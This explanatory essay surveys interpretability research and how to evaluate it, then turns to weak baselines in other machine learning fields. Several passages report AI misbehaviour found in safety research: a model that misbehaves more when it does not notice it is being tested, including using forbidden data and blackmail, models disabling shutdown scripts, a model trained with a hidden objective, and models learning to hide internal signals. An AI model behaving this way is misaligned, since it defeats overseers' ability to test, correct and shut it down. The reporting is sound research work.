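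The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes related experiments with features that the company's researchers found inside the network. One feature, which they called "fake or suspicious content", became more active during training on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* adds that such features responded to a series of emails meant to trick the model into blackmail.

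In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter and could access user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally refused to use it. When researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, the model used the data and stated that doing so violated the policy. Across many scenarios, the less the model mentioned being tested, the more often it misbehaved, although the trend was noisy.

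There are reasons to interpret this result cautiously. Even with its awareness of testing suppressed, the model behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic notes that the model was not necessarily deceiving anyone, because noticing a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. The activity of these features also only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned in a sample of 1,000 from an earlier version of the model, without steering.

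Still, this is probably the best example of interpretability meeting a need outside the field. Anyone deciding whether to release a model wants to know if it would behave as well outside a test. The alternative is to build more realistic tests, which Anthropic also recommends, but steering let the company get an answer from the tests it already had. The example supports simple steering vectors at least as much as SAEs. Unsupervised methods helped find features worth suppressing, but the rise to 8% came from an ordinary steering vector.

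The problem has continued. Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Explanations in ordinary language

By 2026 some researchers who had tested SAEs were working on other ways to find things they weren't looking for. Kantamneni, who had co-led the study of 113 tasks, was also a lead author of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, one that turns an activation into a short written description and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The models are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so no one has to label what the activations mean.

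The finished systems explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. SAEs typically explain about 80%, so the systems are no improvement on the usual reconstruction score, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. Their advantage is that people can read the result directly, without working out what a list of items means.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The written descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. They could confirm this fault without relying on the descriptions.

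The descriptions can also be wrong, sometimes mentioning details that never appeared in the text, such as a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and that claims repeated over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They also tested whether the descriptions matched what the model was doing. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they rewrote the description to mention a mouse and turned the change into a steering vector. Applying the vector at a high enough strength changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

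They then returned to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective, this time using AI agents to investigate it. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the root cause of the model's misalignment more often than agents with baseline tools. The agents with autoencoders could succeed even without the data that had caused the misalignment. This matters because investigators can sometimes find a planted flaw by searching that data, without looking inside the network. SAE research had long lacked this kind of comparison, which tests competing methods on a problem with a hidden answer. But the test covers only one model with a planted flaw, and the same company made the model, the tool and the test.

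## Is usefulness on a task the right test of understanding?

The Google DeepMind team changed course after sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did badly on outside tasks. In December 2025, based on this experience, it advised the whole field to judge research by whether it helps with a task that matters. Other researchers objected that a method can help with a task without teaching anyone how a network works, and that people may learn a great deal about networks long before they can use that knowledge.

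### A goal, a task and a time limit

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which it calls a "North Star". Because such goals usually concern future systems that nobody can study yet, researchers also need a "proxy task", a downstream task on today's models that tracks the goal. For example, a researcher who wants future models to behave the same in tests as outside them could take a current model that behaves better when it notices it is being tested, and try to remove the difference.

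The team considers a task good if success on it should make a researcher more confident that she is closer to the goal. Its SAE work in 2024 mostly lacked such a task. The team reduced reconstruction error without knowing how low the error needed to be, or what a lower error would let anyone do. It had hoped that SAEs would make any activation readable, but thinks that in the first six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper it learned little about whether they could.

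The team warns that Goodhart's law applies to these tasks too. A lie detector that only recognises open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark full of them and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team tells researchers to keep asking how a method could do well on the task without advancing the goal, to test on different kinds of data, and to replace a task when doing well on it no longer indicates progress. This advice is sensible, but researchers will only find the failures they think to look for, and the team offers no rule for telling when a task needs replacing.

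Once researchers have a task, they should try simple methods first. The team did this when it investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing or shutting down took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown did, the model complied every time, so they never had to look inside the network. Confusion may not explain every such case, because Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change.

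The team also leaves room for open exploration, but tries to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working. A researcher who still has no task by then may give herself one extension. She can choose the task after making a discovery. In one project, researchers compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracked to check its work. The researchers suspected that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. They let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

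A finding is more likely to pass a task if researchers choose the task after making the discovery, because they can try several. A worthless finding with a one-in-ten chance of passing any given task has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tasks. A second task, chosen before anyone has tried the finding on it, would guard against this.

The team also wants people to judge the ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer whole networks by its results on tasks instead of by how closely it approximates a network. It wants this work to continue as one bet among several. Asked whether it is just giving up, the team answers "Maybe?" It has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but thinks it now has a better chance of helping to make AI safe.

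### Tasks as a final check

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic, which did the steering work in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, relies on tasks less. According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey finds them useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. The audit work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. When they did, the model blackmailed people more often. The increase was evidence that they had found something, but raising the blackmail rate would have been a bad target, because they wanted to know how the model would really behave, and a vector that simply made the model worse could also have raised the rate.

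Another project started from the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent it. Only then could they ask practical questions, such as whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's time limit would probably have ended this project. The DeepMind team accepts that Lindsey's group has good reasons to relax the limit, since the group gets early access to new models and has unusually good judgement about what to pursue, but doubts that this applies to most researchers. It is also hard to know how well exploring without a clear goal works on average, because researchers rarely write about the times they found nothing.

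*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes a broader test of usefulness. It calls research "actionable" if the findings lead people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not have made otherwise. People might decide to make a model safer, improve a network's design, or, in a doctor's case, overrule a model. The paper grades research on how precisely it specifies an action and how well someone has tested that action. One success it cites is the discovery of *induction heads*, components that help language models pick up patterns in their input. This discovery influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model. Some safety researchers would hesitate to count this as a success, because better designs also speed up AI progress.

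The paper reports that for 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer said the work was not actionable enough. It is hard to infer a rate for the whole field from this figure. It may be too high, because one reviewer's complaint was enough to count. But people who submit to a workshop on this subject are probably trying harder than most to make their work actionable, so the rate elsewhere could be higher.

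### Measures of full understanding

The same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares pursuing it to using a proper debugger on a faulty program instead of printing a few values at a time. The printouts are confusing, while the debugger may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from today's models, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

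Gao agrees that a field needs feedback but thinks this one already has it, and describes two kinds of measure.

- **Feature quality.** Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real ones. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. Suppose it says that a feature responds to the names of rivers, when the feature also responds to lakes. The model would then do worse on text about lakes.
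- **Circuit faithfulness.** Researchers who think a small circuit accounts for a behaviour overwrite the activations that should not matter. In a strict version called *causal scrubbing*, they swap in activations from other inputs that should be equivalent if their explanation is right. Again, performance should not fall.

Every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures that Gao's field can think of, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao finds this encouraging because it leaves plenty of room for visible progress as methods pass stricter and stricter tests. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500, and the explanation left out other parts of the network.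 OpenAI has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and its explanations passed a slightly stricter test.

This comparison makes the newer work look better than it is, as Gao partly acknowledges, because OpenAI trained new networks to have few connections instead of explaining an existing one. Randomly chosen neurons in those networks are also much harder to understand than the neurons in the selected circuits.

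The scores of zero show that a method can fail these measures, which isn't true of several of the scores used for SAEs. But a measure that gives every method zero can't show which method is better, so for now researchers depend on weaker measures to compare them. Researchers also have little reason to adopt a stricter measure, since their results would then look no more impressive than earlier ones. Gao argues that the field should learn to value rigour more. Even then, someone would have to show that a higher score makes AI safer.

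A commenter asked what "full understanding" means. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, the commenter thinks it is unattainable, because no one could hold that much detail in mind. More time for each question wouldn't solve the problem, since hidden structure elsewhere in the network could still make the answer wrong. If Gao's side settles for answers that are only more reliable than those from simpler methods, the commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic, but still wants people to pursue most of these lines of research.

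Another commenter defended the ambitious aim by arguing that developers who use a signal from inside a model to correct it may teach the model to hide that signal. A deeper explanation might help them fix the cause of the problem instead, and might be harder for the model to evade. If so, methods that look equally good on today's tasks could perform very differently later.

### Research before its use is known

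The argument that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be useful also counts against DeepMind's time limit. One reply was that most progress comes from smaller, more predictable steps. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but suspects that too many already do, because they enjoy it. The team adds that the hard part is knowing which ideas are great, and examples chosen from the history of great ideas don't help with that.

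Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, extends the argument to whole fields. People thought number theory was irrelevant until modern encryption needed it, and they dismissed neural networks as a dead end. Potts has watched several areas of AI go from obscure to central, and is wary of dismissing any field outright. These examples have the same weakness as Newton and Darwin, since they leave out the fields that stayed irrelevant. Number theorists also hadn't promised encryption, so the comparison is a much better defense of researchers who simply want to know how networks compute than of those who say their work will make AI safe.

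Potts's argument is stronger where interpretability has already improved models. In 2013, two researchers developed a way to see what an image network was responding to and used it to find a better design. But he concedes he has no comparable success to cite for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. Potts says if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial tests of its behaviour and invest in interpretability for when such tests stopped working.

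The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, later that year, came close to what Potts had in mind. The usual tests had stopped working, and the researchers got an answer by working with the model's activations. But they needed only a simple steering vector and a partial understanding of the model. This supports DeepMind's claim that partial understanding can be useful more than it supports Potts's call for deeper theory.

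### Predictions as a test

Critics of DeepMind's approach argued in 2026 that judging research by task scores discourages work on understanding. Researchers who study a network's internals must do extra work and then compete with people who ignore the internals. Projects survive if they raise a score, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The critics' example is the natural language autoencoder. Its written descriptions may be useful, but nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text.

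This worry has a precedent in AI itself. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field postponed that goal to pursue scores that were easier to read. That choice produced highly capable machines that interpretability researchers are now trying to understand.

DeepMind's essay answers much of this by separating methods from explanations. New methods should beat baselines, the essay argues, but someone who claims to have explained something only has to make a prediction that could turn out wrong, preferably in terms that don't depend on interpretability. For example, some members of the team had claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If so, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests, and it does. This tests understanding,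 even though nobody would want the resulting model as a product.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, go further and ask that claims about a model be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes it choose the masculine form could be responding to doctors, which would suggest a bias about professions, or just to men. Repeating the experiment on similar sentences wouldn't show which explanation is right, so researchers would need to test a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor or a doctor who isn't a man.

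Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, against the three requirements and judge that none clearly meets them all. Probes do best, with one "yes" and two "maybes". These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but they show that a method can be useful on tasks while the explanations people draw from it remain uncertain.

### Explaining a model by predicting its accuracy

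The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that develops ways to check whether advanced AI is safe, has made prediction a much stricter test of understanding. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, treats an explanation of a model as an estimate of the model's accuracy, calculated from its internal numbers.

The usual way to find a model's accuracy is *sampling*, which means running it on random inputs and counting the correct answers. If the true accuracy is p, the typical error after N runs is

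√(p(1 − p) / N)

For a model that is right 95.3% of the time, this error is about 2 percentage points after 100 runs and 0.2 after 10,000. ARC wants to get at least as close, with the same amount of computing, by reasoning from the model's structure. It calls such a method *mechanistic*.

The difference is clearest when a mechanistic method does badly. Suppose a network takes twenty yes-or-no inputs, which gives about a million possible combinations, and a rough analysis gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0. Someone tries a hundred combinations, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic method would give about 0.0001, a hundred divided by a million, because the analysis provides no reason to expect the other outputs to be like the ones checked. It can give 1 only if someone finds the feature of the network that makes the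 output 1. A mechanistic method that does as well as sampling on every network therefore has to use the reasons for the networks' behaviour.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how understanding a model could help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three unrelated conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ sampled runs to see the failure once. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

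An explanation could pass the test just by containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, and limits its length to roughly the size of the network. ARC doesn't require the explanation to be readable by people, since an algorithm will use it. Dropping that requirement avoids the objection that no one could hold a whole model in mind, but it gives up what most people mean by understanding. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

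ARC had no particular way to tell whether its methods were good enough before it adopted this test. It now has a measure and a threshold, but it has not set a date for reaching that threshold.

### Three tiny models

ARC tried these ideas on small networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network has 10 parameters, which are numbers set during training. Its list has only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to find the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries.

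The network has two outputs, one for each position, and chooses the position with the larger output. ARC showed that the possible inputs fall into six wedge-shaped regions, and that within each region the difference between the outputs is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. The network is right if this is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In four of the regions, it is enough to check which of a₀ and a₁ is bigger to prove that the network is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the network can go wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are nearly the same. The inputs it gets wrong make up about

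1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000

of the total, which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. It would have taken tens of thousands of runs to get this close by sampling.

ARC also has a method, *surprise accounting*, for checking whether the explanation is complete. Each fact the explanation relies on counts as a surprise, measured in bits. A fact that had an even chance of being true adds 1 bit, and a coincidence with a chance of one in 2¹¹ adds 11.

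| What ARC had to check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them were larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ was bigger in four regions | 4 bits |
| That a₀ and a₁ were almost equal in two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

Any remaining surprise in the model's accuracy would add to the total, but there is almost none here. ARC counts a model as fully understood if the total is no larger than the amount of selection, also in bits, that went into training it. ARC didn't measure this selection, but finds 40 bits plausible because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. The researchers could also write down a version that never makes a mistake, whose two outputs are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁.

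Checking every region soon becomes impossible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of computational steps. For the next model, ARC had to find approximate symmetries that let it handle many regions at once.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient | 100% |
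| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate | 99%, with more neurons |

ARC thinks it more or less understands the 32-parameter model but not the 432-parameter one. It does know a good deal about the larger model. One neuron holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others hold the maximum with some other number left out. This is clever because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used the idea to build a more accurate network by hand. But 11 of the trained model's 16 neurons remain largely unexplained, and ARC could not use what it knew to produce a competitive estimate of the model's accuracy.

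This partial account might well have counted as a success in an ordinary paper. ARC's test shows how much is missing, even though the network is tiny compared with a language model with billions of parameters. That is a serious problem for Gao's programme, but less so for DeepMind's, which never needed a complete account.

### A public contest

In 2026 ARC invited the public to improve on its methods in a contest run with AIcrowd, a competition platform. Entrants received networks with random parameters and had to predict the average activation of each neuron in the last layer, using a fixed amount of computation. ARC started with random networks because trained ones are much harder. Its methods had already beaten sampling on wide random networks, but they broke down as the networks got deeper. The organisers expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling, but they allowed any method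 and judged entries by their scores.

Sampling methods mostly won the first phase, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. In August, jamesrahenry, a security engineer who placed 133rd of 311 entrants, reviewed the published methods. Formulas that tracked the activations from layer to layer could not compete. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value and found that even this version would have placed only about fifth.

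Some of the best published entries improved their sampling by spreading inputs as evenly as possible over all directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reported a score 4.2 times better than that of the contest's reference sampler on the public networks. But the entry used the same set of directions for every network, and choosing them required no knowledge of any particular network.

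The contest also ran into Goodhart's law. Some entrants seem to have used hundreds of submissions to tune their methods to the 50 public networks, which were unusually easy. The organisers had kept another 50 networks hidden to guard against such tuning, but the scores on those were not yet public when jamesrahenry wrote. Two entries at the top of the public ranking had scores about a thousand times better than any published method could explain. Other entrants worked out that these scores couldn't be genuine, and the organisers removed the two entries.

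The second phase, which closed to entries on 17 October, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and only 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. This shape should suit formulas better, because in jamesrahenry's experiments formulas did better relative to plain sampling as networks became wider and worse as they became deeper. An early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), took 75% of its answer from a formula and 25% from sampling, and improved on its baseline by about 25% on the public networks.

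Besides scoring entries, ARC set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that, in its own judgement, most improved understanding of the problem. It told entrants in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models. One such constant came from the first phase, when two teams independently found that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 made it roughly three times better, but nobody could explain why.

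Even with a precise task and a strong baseline, ARC needed people to judge whether they had learned anything from an entry. Good results are weak evidence of understanding when an unexplained constant can produce them. Bad results can be more informative, because anyone who completely understands the 432-parameter model should be able to work out how often it is right, and failing to do so is evidence against a claim of complete understanding.

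## How have other parts of machine learning found that reported gains were not real?

ARC's contest gave every entrant the same task and computing budget, and withheld some test data. Speech and language researchers had taken up such contests in the 1980s, after sponsors lost patience with work whose progress nobody could check. The contests made methods much easier to compare. But in several parts of machine learning, auditors later reviewed years of published improvements and found that many shrank or vanished in a fair comparison.

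### Pierce's two attacks

In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John R. Pierce of Bell Labs. The committee was to advise the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency on machine translation (Nelson, 1967). In *Language and Machines* (1966), it concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation (quoted in Hirst, 2013).

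Six years earlier, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be possible, because a translator often needs knowledge of the world to decide what a word means. His best-known example was "the box was in the pen". A person knows that a toy box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen. He thought a computer could never have enough such knowledge.

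ALPAC's main report was only 34 pages long and had twenty appendices. Hutchins (1996) thinks some of the appendices had as much impact as the report itself, especially John Carroll's study, in which readers rated human and machine translations.

The report's reputation for killing the field in the United States is exaggerated. Nelson wrote that sponsors had already been cutting funds for four or five years, and Hutchins notes that projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins also thinks the committee was right that the translations were poor and did not seem to justify their cost.

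Pierce turned to speech recognition in 1969, in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America called "Whither speech recognition?". Furui (2015) summarises the argument in *Whither Speech Recognition?*. On a noisy train, native speakers can follow a conversation that even a fluent foreigner cannot, because they constantly guess what comes next. Pierce inferred that a general speech recogniser would need something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also accused the researchers of deceit and of wasting money, and complained that they were not doing experiments and had gained no basic, certain knowledge.

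Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for some years. Such research continued elsewhere after the letter. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, had a speech programme from 1971 to 1976, according to a historical presentation from the Saras Institute.

### The common task

*Emerging trends* (Church, 2017) credits Charles Wayne with restarting US funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s. Wayne answered Pierce by making evaluation central. DARPA adopted what researchers now call the *common task* method, which *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) describes as shared objectives, data and ways of evaluating results.

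In a typical contest, the organisers give every team the same recordings to train on. They then release new recordings, and an outside body, such as the US standards agency NIST, scores the transcripts that the teams send back. A standard score for speech is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

If someone says "show me flights from Boston to Denver" and the system writes "show me flight from Austin Denver", it gets two words wrong and omits one. That is three errors in seven words, an error rate of 43%.

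This addressed the deceit Pierce had complained about. Companies at the time advertised speech recognisers as more than 99% correct, and buyers could not tell whether two such claims referred to equally difficult speech. The common task also let researchers see progress from year to year. Researchers in other fields, including protein structure prediction, have run similar contests.

Speech recognition and machine translation are now part of everyday life. Faster computers, far more data and neural networks all helped, so it is hard to say how much the common task contributed. Pierce seems to have been right that the methods of 1969 were not leading to a general speech recogniser. His argument was a much weaker reason to abandon the goal, for much the same reason that chlorine's atomic weight was a poor reason to abandon Prout's idea.

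### How real gains can add up to nothing

In 1992 NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) began running a common task for document retrieval, the problem behind search engines. Teams received a large collection of documents and a list of queries, and ranked the documents for each query. Human assessors decided which documents were relevant.

The usual score is *average precision*. For each relevant document, one takes the share of documents down to that point in the ranking that are relevant, and then averages these shares. If a query has three relevant documents and a system ranks them 1st, 3rd and 6th, the score is

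(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 ≈ 0.72

Researchers average this over all the queries. On the news collections that TREC used, good systems scored around 0.3.

After each contest, the collection stayed available, and researchers used it to test new ideas for years, but nobody required them to start from the best earlier system. Suppose ten papers appear over ten years, and each adds a new idea to a simple system that scores 0.22 and raises its score to 0.25, a gain of about 14%. Because each paper starts again from 0.22, none scores above 0.25, whereas ten gains of 0.03 that built on one another would have reached 0.52. An old system that scores 0.28 with careful tuning would beat all ten.

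Nobody in this example has cheated, and every gain may be statistically significant. A significance test only shows whether the new method really beats the baseline in the paper, not whether that baseline was any good.

Gains over a weak baseline often overlap, so combining the ten ideas may yield less than the sum of their separate gains. For instance, one idea might add synonyms to the query, while another adds words from the documents that ranked highest in a first search. Both make up for words that the user left out, so a system that already has one may gain little from the other.

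*The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) describes two unnamed papers from that year that proposed neural networks for ranking. Lin tuned an old method that expands queries with words from the top-ranked documents, and tested it on the same collection with the same data split.

| Average precision | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best non-neural baseline in the paper | 0.2865 | 0.250 |
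| The paper's best neural method | 0.2971 | 0.272 |
| Old method after Lin's tuning | 0.2973 | 0.2991 |

Lin tuned the old method in two ways, and the table shows the better result for each paper. The other result was slightly below the neural method in Paper 1 (0.2954) but still well above the neural method in Paper 2.

Lin suspects that most of the difference comes from unequal effort. Researchers tune their own method carefully but have less reason to tune the baseline, since a stronger baseline makes their gain look smaller. He doesn't accuse anyone of neglecting the baseline deliberately. Published descriptions of a method also leave out many small choices, and four systems described as using the same standard formula produced rankings of noticeably different quality.

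### Twenty years of document retrieval

Lin was repeating a warning from *Improvements that don't add up* (2009), for which Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues collected published scores on TREC collections. Their workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, describes the sample as 108 papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008, 90 of which focused on the quality of the rankings. Members of the team had written four of the papers.

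Scores for ordinary document search showed no upward trend over the decade. Only three papers reported a higher score than the best automatic system in the original contest. That is a demanding standard, because the best of many entries may have been partly lucky, but later researchers had the advantage of knowing the test. Terrier, a retrieval system that anyone could download, was a weaker standard, but its score of 0.248 on one of the collections was still better than all but four of the results published on that collection since Terrier's release in 2005.

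The audit also found why researchers had not noticed this. They kept selecting or combining parts of the standard test collections, so the 108 papers used 83 different collections and few results were directly comparable. In a companion study, Armstrong and colleagues ran the same five public systems on nine collections from 1994 to 2005 and used the results as a common baseline for the original contest entries. Those entries had not improved overall either.

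Published scores kept rising on only one task, from 2003, in which systems had to find the key web pages on a topic. The audit's method could therefore detect progress where it existed, which makes the flat results elsewhere more convincing.

According to Lin, the audit had more than 130 citations by October 2018, and researchers had held whole workshops on the issues it raised. The audit's team had also set up a public database where researchers could compare their systems with earlier ones. To see whether habits had changed, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, searched for every paper from 2005 to 2018 that reported results on the TREC collection Lin had used, and found 109 with usable scores.

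- In 36 papers (33%), the baseline was below the median entry in the original 2004 contest.
- In 25 papers (23%), even the best new result was below that median.
- In 65 papers (60%), the best new result was below the old query-expansion method with its default settings.
- Only six papers beat the best entry from 2004, and the highest score dated from 2009.

Some of these papers had other aims, such as making search faster, so a low score wasn't always a failure. But it is hard to see any effect of the earlier warning in these figures.

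Yang and colleagues also added each of five neural models to the tuned query-expansion method to test whether they could improve a strong baseline. Only one made a statistically significant difference, raising the score from 0.303 to 0.315. In its original paper, the same model had raised a weaker baseline from 0.255 to 0.279, a gain about twice as large.

### The gains that came after the audit

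Lin withdrew his attack on neural ranking a year later, in *The neural hype, justified!*. The language model BERT had appeared in October 2018, and researchers soon used it to rank documents. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey by Lin and colleagues, describes the results as clearly better than any before them. Google also adopted BERT in its search engine.

According to the survey, most of the older methods counted exact matches between words, so a search for "tragic love story" could miss a text about "star-crossed lovers". The earlier neural models were supposed to solve this, but Yang and colleagues had suggested that TREC provided too few relevance judgements to teach a network which different words have similar meanings. BERT's success fits this explanation, because BERT had learned from a huge amount of ordinary text before being trained to rank.

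So the audits were right about the previous twenty years, but they would have been a poor basis for predicting the next two. Ranking could still improve, and neural networks could improve it, though the lack of progress might have suggested otherwise. Retrieval researchers took the solution from a neighbouring field rather than reaching it by gradually improving their own methods.

The strong baselines were still useful, because BERT's gains also held up against the methods that Lin had spent months defending. If BERT had only beaten a neglected baseline, its gains would have looked the same as the many reported before.

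### Recommendations and image search

*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), by Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, audited research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products. The team examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar tastes had liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat those simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

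A longer study from the same group in 2021 found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods, which suggests that the original result wasn't just due to the group's choice of papers. But the tests used public datasets, which are small compared with a large online shop's customer records. Neural methods may well do better with more data, as Lin conceded for search engines, but outsiders can't check results that depend on a company's private records.

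In *metric learning*, researchers train a network to place similar images close together, so that a photograph of a car lands near other photographs of the same model. Papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods from the 2000s. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave and colleagues argued that much of this gain did not come from the methods the papers proposed. Newer papers often used a stronger underlying network than the older papers they compared themselves with. Many also used the test data to tune their methods, which inflates the final score.

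Musgrave and colleagues retrained old and new methods with the same network, tuned each the same amount, and made no choices based on the test data. They found that the improvements over time on three standard image collections were "marginal at best". They released their code so that others could repeat the comparison.

Image analysis improved enormously in those years, partly because the underlying networks got better. But the papers credited the wrong component, so a team that read them and spent a year on a new training objective would have worked on the part that made the least difference.

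### Fluids and genes

Weak baselines can be harder to spot when machine learning competes with an older science. Engineers simulate the flow of air and water by solving equations on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A trained neural network can produce an answer very quickly. In a 2024 review, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim found 76 articles reporting that machine learning beat a standard numerical method, and judged that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline.

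They asked that a fair comparison match the methods on either accuracy or running time, and that it use a numerical method that is efficient for the problem. An invented example shows why accuracy matters. A network takes 1 second and has an error of 1%, while a standard solver on a fine grid takes 100 seconds and has an error of 0.001%. The network is a hundred times faster in this comparison, but if the solver can reach an error of 1% in half a second on a coarse grid, the network is half as fast at equal accuracy.

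McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers left out unfavourable results. This makes the problem worse, because readers can't correct for unpublished experiments the way they can for a weak baseline that the paper describes.

Their finding doesn't extend to every use of machine learning on fluids. In weather forecasting, researchers had to compare their models with the forecasts that weather services issue, a very strong baseline. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learning model alongside its physics-based one since 2025.

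The audit of gene research came while the field was still young. Biologists would like to predict how a cell responds when they change one or two of its genes, because there are too many pairs of genes to test them all. Several groups had trained large models for this on data from millions of cells. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared five of these models and two other deep-learning models against very simple baselines.

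The main data came from an experiment that activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single activations and half of the pairs, and then predicted the effects of activating the other 62 pairs. One baseline added the two single effects. If activating gene A raises the activity of some third gene by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts 1.5 for the pair. All the deep-learning models had larger errors than this baseline.

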